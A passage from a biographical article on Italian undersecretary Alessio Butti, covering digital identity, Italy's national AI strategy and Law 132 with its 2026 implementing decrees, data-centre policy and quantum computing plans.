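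New rules then favoured the identity card more openly. At the hearing Butti had described pilot versions of a digital driving licence and health card in the IO app. The government later built these into IT-Wallet, its digital wallet for official documents. Punto Informatico reported in August 2026 that only the identity card would give access to all of the wallet's functions, and that SPID should stop working with IT-Wallet and IO by August 2027, though this date is indicative.

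Supporters of the change can point to EU policy and to the advantages of a free credential from the state. But SPID works and people are used to it. Users logged in with it 105 million times in March alone, according to AgID figures cited by Punto Informatico. A forced switch could cut some people off from services if they have an old paper card, have lost their codes or struggle with the app. The case for the card is reasonable in the long run, but the government has not yet shown that it can move so many users by 2027.

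### Como

Butti has done some of his government work in his home area. The first ComoLake conference, on digital technology, took place at Villa Erba in Cernobbio, just outside Como, from 5 to 7 October 2023. According to Espansione TV, he then presented its conclusions at an informal meeting of EU telecoms ministers in León, Spain, and called the meeting his first chance to set out Italy's digital vision in an international forum. There he gave a new target of 74.6% of people having basic digital skills by 2030.

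In December 2024 ANSA reported Butti's announcement that the budget law included €6 million for the bicentenary of the death of Alessandro Volta, the inventor of the electric battery and Como's most famous scientist. The law would provide €2 million a year from 2025 to 2027. Butti credited the funding to his own "intense work" over the previous months and said he would set up a national committee to organise the events, much as he had proposed for Giuseppe Terragni in 2001.

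## Artificial intelligence in office: the strategy, the national law and his stated views, 2023–2026

Butti left artificial intelligence out of the programme he presented in December 2022, but within a year it had become one of his main subjects. He set up by decree a committee of thirteen experts at the Department for Digital Transformation to help write a national AI strategy. The government presented it to the foreign press on 9 November 2023. According to *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), a press release from AgID, the government's digital agency, Italy was about to take over the G7 presidency and wanted a leading role in AI.

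### The committee and the strategy

Gianluigi Greco, a professor of computer science at the University of Calabria and president of the Italian association for AI, coordinated the committee. Most of the others were academics, in fields from astrophysics to constitutional law. Paolo Benanti, who advised Pope Francis on AI, and the science communicator Marco Camisani Calzolari were also members. No member represented a company or a trade union.

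The government expected the strategy in early 2024 and published it that July. It covers 2024 to 2026 and deals with research, public administration, companies and education.

In June 2026 Butti installed a new committee, again of thirteen members under Greco, to update the strategy. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Governo* lists only four of Greco's original colleagues among the members. Four of the newcomers represent ministries or the legal office of the Presidency of the Council, whereas the first committee had no ministry officials. Their presence may make the next strategy easier to carry out, but it also makes the advice less independent of the government. The members work unpaid and under a confidentiality agreement until 31 January 2027, a month after the current strategy ends.

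### The G7 meetings

On 14 March 2024 Butti visited the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, ahead of a G7 meeting on AI in the city (FBK's *Butti* (2024)). Another G7 technology meeting took place on 15 October in Cernobbio, where he had held his ComoLake conference a year earlier. A photograph in il Giornale shows him at the press conference. For that year's G7, the OECD and UNESCO prepared a guide to AI in the public sector, a subject close to his responsibilities. But G7 declarations do not bind governments, and the national law had far more practical effect.

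### Who made the law

| Date | Step | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2024 | Approval of the government's bill | Council of Ministers |
| 20 March 2025 | First vote in favour | Senate |
| 25 June 2025 | Vote in favour, with amendments | Chamber of Deputies |
| 17 September 2025 | Final vote, 77 to 55 with 2 abstentions | Senate |
| 10 October 2025 | Law 132 comes into force | – |
| 10 June 2026 | Preliminary approval of two implementing decrees | Council of Ministers |
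| 4 August 2026 | Final approval of both decrees | Council of Ministers |

The bill's formal sponsors were Meloni and the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, not Butti, according to the title page of the Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The original text covered the national strategy, the supervisory authorities, support for the industry, copyright and criminal penalties, according to Business24. Copyright and criminal penalties lay largely outside Butti's field. When the law passed, Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary for publishing, spoke for the government on copyright and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio).

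His main contribution probably came earlier, through the committee. Butti told Paolo Alfieri of the Catholic daily Avvenire that a substantial part of the committee's work had gone into the bill (Alfieri, in *Lavoro, ricerca e diritti fondamentali*). This is his own account, but it is plausible because the committee was already active when the government drafted the text.

Butti overstated how early Italy had started. He told Astorri in an interview, *«Ora un campione italiano dell'intelligenza artificiale»*, that the government began before the EU AI Act reached the trilogue, the final negotiations between the EU's institutions. Those talks began in June 2023, five months before the committee's presentation, so the claim could only be true of earlier preparatory work. Italy was still the first EU member state with a comprehensive national law on AI, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's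 briefing *La nuova legge italiana sull'IA* (2025).

### What the law does

The law has 28 articles, many of them statements of principle. Its central rule is that AI may support a decision but a person must remain responsible for it. Only judges, for example, may decide how to interpret the law and weigh the evidence. Butti told his local newspaper that the same applies in healthcare and public administration, where he expected AI to help with diagnosis, routine paperwork and public help desks (Roncoroni, in *I vantaggi dell'"AI Act" «Meno costi, dati sicuri e imprese competitive»*).

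Two existing agencies, AgID and the national cybersecurity agency (ACN), share most of the supervision. The EU AI Act requires each country to have a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. AgID is Italy's notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify high-risk AI systems. ACN does most of the market surveillance, which means it checks systems on sale or in use and can order corrections. It is also Italy's contact point with the EU. Other authorities keep their own responsibilities. Butti told Roncoroni that ACN would act on a security failure, the privacy authority on misuse of personal data, and the police and courts on crimes such as deepfake fraud.

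The Presidency of the Council has to update the national strategy every two years, and parliament receives a report on it each year. The law also made it an offence, punishable by one to five years in prison, to cause harm by spreading AI-made fake images, video or voices. Butti wanted to add a round-the-clock task force against manipulated content, though he told Alfieri that the problem also required international agreements.

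One change to the law went against Butti's earlier position. An early version would have required public bodies to keep their servers in Italy, but the final text lets them use systems hosted abroad that meet security criteria. Alfieri reported that lawmakers weakened the requirement to avoid a conflict with EU rules on the free movement of data. The final law therefore does little about the Cloud Act risk Butti had raised in 2022.

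### Butti's case for a national law

Butti argued that Italy needed its own AI law, although the EU AI Act already applies there directly, because the EU regulation covers only part of the subject. He said the Italian law sets rules on defence, security and criminal liability, which are outside the EU's powers, and sets out principles for sectors from health to justice (Cruciani, 2025, *Intelligenza artificiale, sì alla legge. C'è un miliardo*). He called the two laws complementary.

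The argument is strongest on defence and criminal law and weaker on ethics. Butti told Alfieri that the EU regulation does not treat ethics in detail, but it bans several practices on ethical grounds, including some forms of social scoring. Italy also has limited room to add requirements. At a 2024 conference where Butti also spoke, Roberto Viola, the European Commission's director general for digital policy, said that no member state could legislate on AI safety because the rules had to be the same across Europe (Marco Alfieri (2024), in *Butti*).

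His second argument was that companies benefit from clear limits. He told Da Rold, in *Butti*, that critics who saw only red tape made him smile. "Boundaries" were necessary, he said, because AI's potential and risks were both "enormous". He said clear rules would also reduce uncertainty for investors and help small companies bring a prototype to market. At the 2024 conference he had argued more cautiously that some constraints are essential when nobody really knows where a technology is heading. But he also agreed there that Europe was better at regulating than at investing and finishing projects.

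### The critics and his replies

#### "Too general"

Some observers thought the law was too vague and left the real rules to later decrees. Butti told Avvenire that this was "not correct". He pointed to the €1 billion for investment, the choice of two existing agencies, and the law's references to ethical and social principles in line with the constitution.

This did not really answer the criticism, because a company learns little about its obligations from the size of an investment fund or the name of its supervisor. Later events also supported the critics. The draft decree on the authorities' powers and training alone had 51 articles, according to the privacy authority (Garante Privacy, 2026), almost twice as many as the law itself. Companies waited about a year for the certainty Butti had promised in September 2025.

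#### "€1 billion is too little"

Antonio Nicita, deputy leader of the Democratic Party's senators, said that spending only €1 billion on such an important technology showed how little the government believed in it. He added that the sum was hard to reconcile with the majority's talk of digital sovereignty. Luigi Nave, a senator from the Five Star Movement, called the comparison with France and Germany "disastrous".

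Butti had already acknowledged at the 2024 conference that €1 billion was "not enough", although he thought it put Italy among Europe's leaders in public funding, and said the country had to attract private money as well. In October 2025 he told Astorri that the government was considering a guarantee fund only for AI. The state lender CDP invests the money by taking stakes in companies through its venture capital arm. Butti defended this approach, arguing that judging projects case by case was the right way to use public funds.

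The €1 billion that Butti said in 2024 Italy had "invested" is a ceiling. It covers cybersecurity and related technologies as well as AI, and the money comes from an existing venture capital fund. By June 2026 CDP's venture capital arm had allocated €313 million to AI, reaching more than 150 start-ups, according to the Consiglio dei Ministri (2026). More than €500 million was due to follow over three years. The programme is a serious one for Italian start-ups, but probably far too small to produce the "national champion" in AI that Butti wants.

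#### Supervisors inside the government

AgID and ACN answer to the government, which also uses AI in its offices and police forces. The EU AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, and that may be harder for an agency investigating its political superiors.

When Astorri asked why he had not chosen another body, Butti said it was a "political choice" to use two agencies within the Presidency of the Council that already had relevant expertise. He said Spain had done something similar, though with a new agency, and that authorities such as the communications regulator Agcom would keep their powers. Using existing staff is a good practical reason for the choice, especially with a small budget, but it does not make the agencies more independent. Spain's example shows only that another government accepted a similar arrangement.

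The implementing decree partly deals with the problem by having the privacy authority, which is independent of the government, supervise AI used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. These are among the areas where people have most to fear from a supervisor close to the government. The final text defines these powers more clearly than the first draft, according to ANCE's *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026).

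### The decrees of 2026

At least two implementing decrees were in force by December 2026. Legislative Decree 160, which covers police use of AI and civil and criminal liability, took effect on 30 September (NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026)). Legislative Decree 179, which covers the authorities, penalties, training and work, followed on 23 October (Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*).

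Alfredo Mantovano, the senior undersecretary who acts as secretary to the cabinet, announced the package in June (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*), and the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, defended the police rules. Butti also took part in the press conference. *AI, dal Cdm ok ai decreti* (Federica Meta, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "serves the Republic and does not replace the Republic".

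The liability rules make it easier to claim compensation. Someone harmed by an AI system can ask for its technical documents, and a court can presume that a breach of the rules caused the damage. The June draft also made it a crime to omit or tamper with safety measures in a high-risk system when this creates a concrete danger to life, public safety or state security. Negligence counts only if it is gross, so an ordinary technical error is not enough.

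The police rules were more controversial. The draft allowed live facial recognition to prevent specific, serious threats or to find missing people and victims of certain crimes. It required a court to authorise its use for particular people and a limited area, for no more than fifteen days at a time unless the court granted an extension. Piantedosi said this would not be "Big Brother" (Sky TG24's *Governo, ok Cdm a decreti su IA* (2026)). Domani's *L'Ia all'italiana* reported criminal lawyers' objection that the system would identify a whole crowd in advance instead of searching for one suspect. Both descriptions are partly right, because the police may be looking for one person but the cameras have to scan everyone who passes.

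The rules on work also leave a gap in the principle of human responsibility. When the law passed, the trade union confederation CGIL called it a missed opportunity because it gave workers information about AI but no new power to bargain over it. The decree went further by voiding dismissals based only on automated processing. But its final text does not treat searching for and selecting job applicants as a final hiring decision, even when this excludes someone from the next stage. An algorithm could therefore reject most applicants before a person makes the decision that the law protects.

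### Data centres and sovereignty

In 2026 Butti talked increasingly about the infrastructure behind AI. He told il Giornale in November that requests to connect data centres to the electricity grid had risen from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 100 gigawatts in August 2026. He feared that centres serving only commercial content could take capacity away from healthcare, security and transport.

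He proposed to sort data centres by what they do:

| Class | Use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Everyday digital services | Email, general cloud services, streaming |
| B | Running AI models that are already trained | A hospital analysing X-rays |
| C | Training large models and advanced supercomputing | Companies and researchers building their own models |

Butti wanted Italy to expand class C in particular. Developers would have to explain what they planned to compute, what they would do with the waste heat, who would control the data and how much capacity Italian researchers would get. A developer that reserved power but missed its deadlines would lose the reservation.

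The last condition is sensible, because speculative requests can block real projects. The classes may be harder to apply, since Butti accepted that one centre could do all three kinds of work and operators can change what they run. The government was also approving large projects before it had the criteria. On 4 August the Council of Ministers declared two data-centre programmes worth about €6.8 billion of national strategic interest, one near Milan and one at a former coal mine in Sardinia. Parliament was still working on the bill that would give the government powers to reform the sector.

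In the Il Sole 24 Ore interview *Data centres require energy planning; it is short-sighted to rule out SRMs*, Butti wanted more renewables and storage to power data centres, and thought it would be "short-sighted" to rule out small modular nuclear reactors. He also defended "selective and proportionate sovereignty", under which ordinary cloud services would stay open to foreign companies, while public data, health, defence and energy would face stricter rules on security and control. He was more precise than in his 2022 warning, and accepted that Italy needs American investment.

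He also told reporters in June 2026 that the government was working on a "data agency" to protect sovereignty and improve the quality of public data (Zazoom's *Tech sottosegretario Butti* (2026)). It is unclear what powers the agency would have or how it would divide work with AgID.

### Quantum computing

Butti's interministerial committee adopted a national strategy for quantum technologies in 2025. Quantum computers use the behaviour of very small particles to perform some calculations that would take ordinary computers far too long. The research ministry had put €229 million into quantum technologies between 2021 and 2024, mostly from the recovery plan, and Butti wanted to replace this with funding planned over several years. He told Cimmarusti (2026), in *«Dopo il Pnrr servono finanziamenti più stabili»*, that Italian research was strong but fragmented and that the country had few quantum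 start-ups.

His largest project is Q-Arca, a proposed national centre for supercomputing, AI and quantum computing that his office is developing with the defence ministry. Butti spoke to Il Sole 24 Ore of its "launch", but it was still at the feasibility stage in September 2026, according to il Giornale's *Dal quantum al 6G, la missione di Butti negli Stati Uniti* (2026). He promoted it that month on a trip to the United States, with meetings planned at the White House and the Pentagon. He said technological sovereignty meant having enough knowledge to choose partners and negotiate credibly, not "impossible self-sufficiency".

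On 23 October he presented the government's plans for AI and quantum technology at the Vatican (Zazoom's *IA e quantum il piano del Governo dal Vaticano Butti* (2026)). A day later, in Naples, he predicted that combining the two would be extremely good for humanity but said it needed rules, laws and sanctions, with people at the centre. But the government has been fairly lenient on sanctions. Its June draft set maximum fines below the EU's ceilings, as the EU AI Act allows. In the same speech, reported by OlbiaNotizie (2026), Butti claimed that Italy's government was the first in Europe to issue a quantum strategy, although France had announced one in January 2021.

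### The risks he names

Most of the risks Butti discusses involve people misusing AI or a country depending on others for it. He has named deepfakes, fraud, defamation, fabricated evidence, data leaks and pressure on the electricity grid. He told Alfieri that new technologies would increasingly affect the balance between democracies and authoritarian states. He mostly blamed human carelessness for data security problems, and he advised small businesses in Como to train their staff and keep sensitive information out of unprotected systems.

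He added a broader concern on 26 November 2026, at an event held by the news agency Adnkronos. He said that innovation speeds up further when AI helps to design other technology, that technology often changes faster than people can understand its effects, and that rules may be obsolete before lawmakers approve them (Adnkronos' *Butti*). He called for "fewer rules, more vision", along with investment in skills and research. A month earlier he had stressed laws and sanctions. The two positions are compatible if he wants a few durable rules, but Italy's law and its long implementing decrees do not obviously fit that approach.

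Butti saw this acceleration mainly as an opportunity, because it would leave more time for people's problems. He has no known statements on loss of control over AI, human extinction or the risks of frontier models (the most advanced AI systems).
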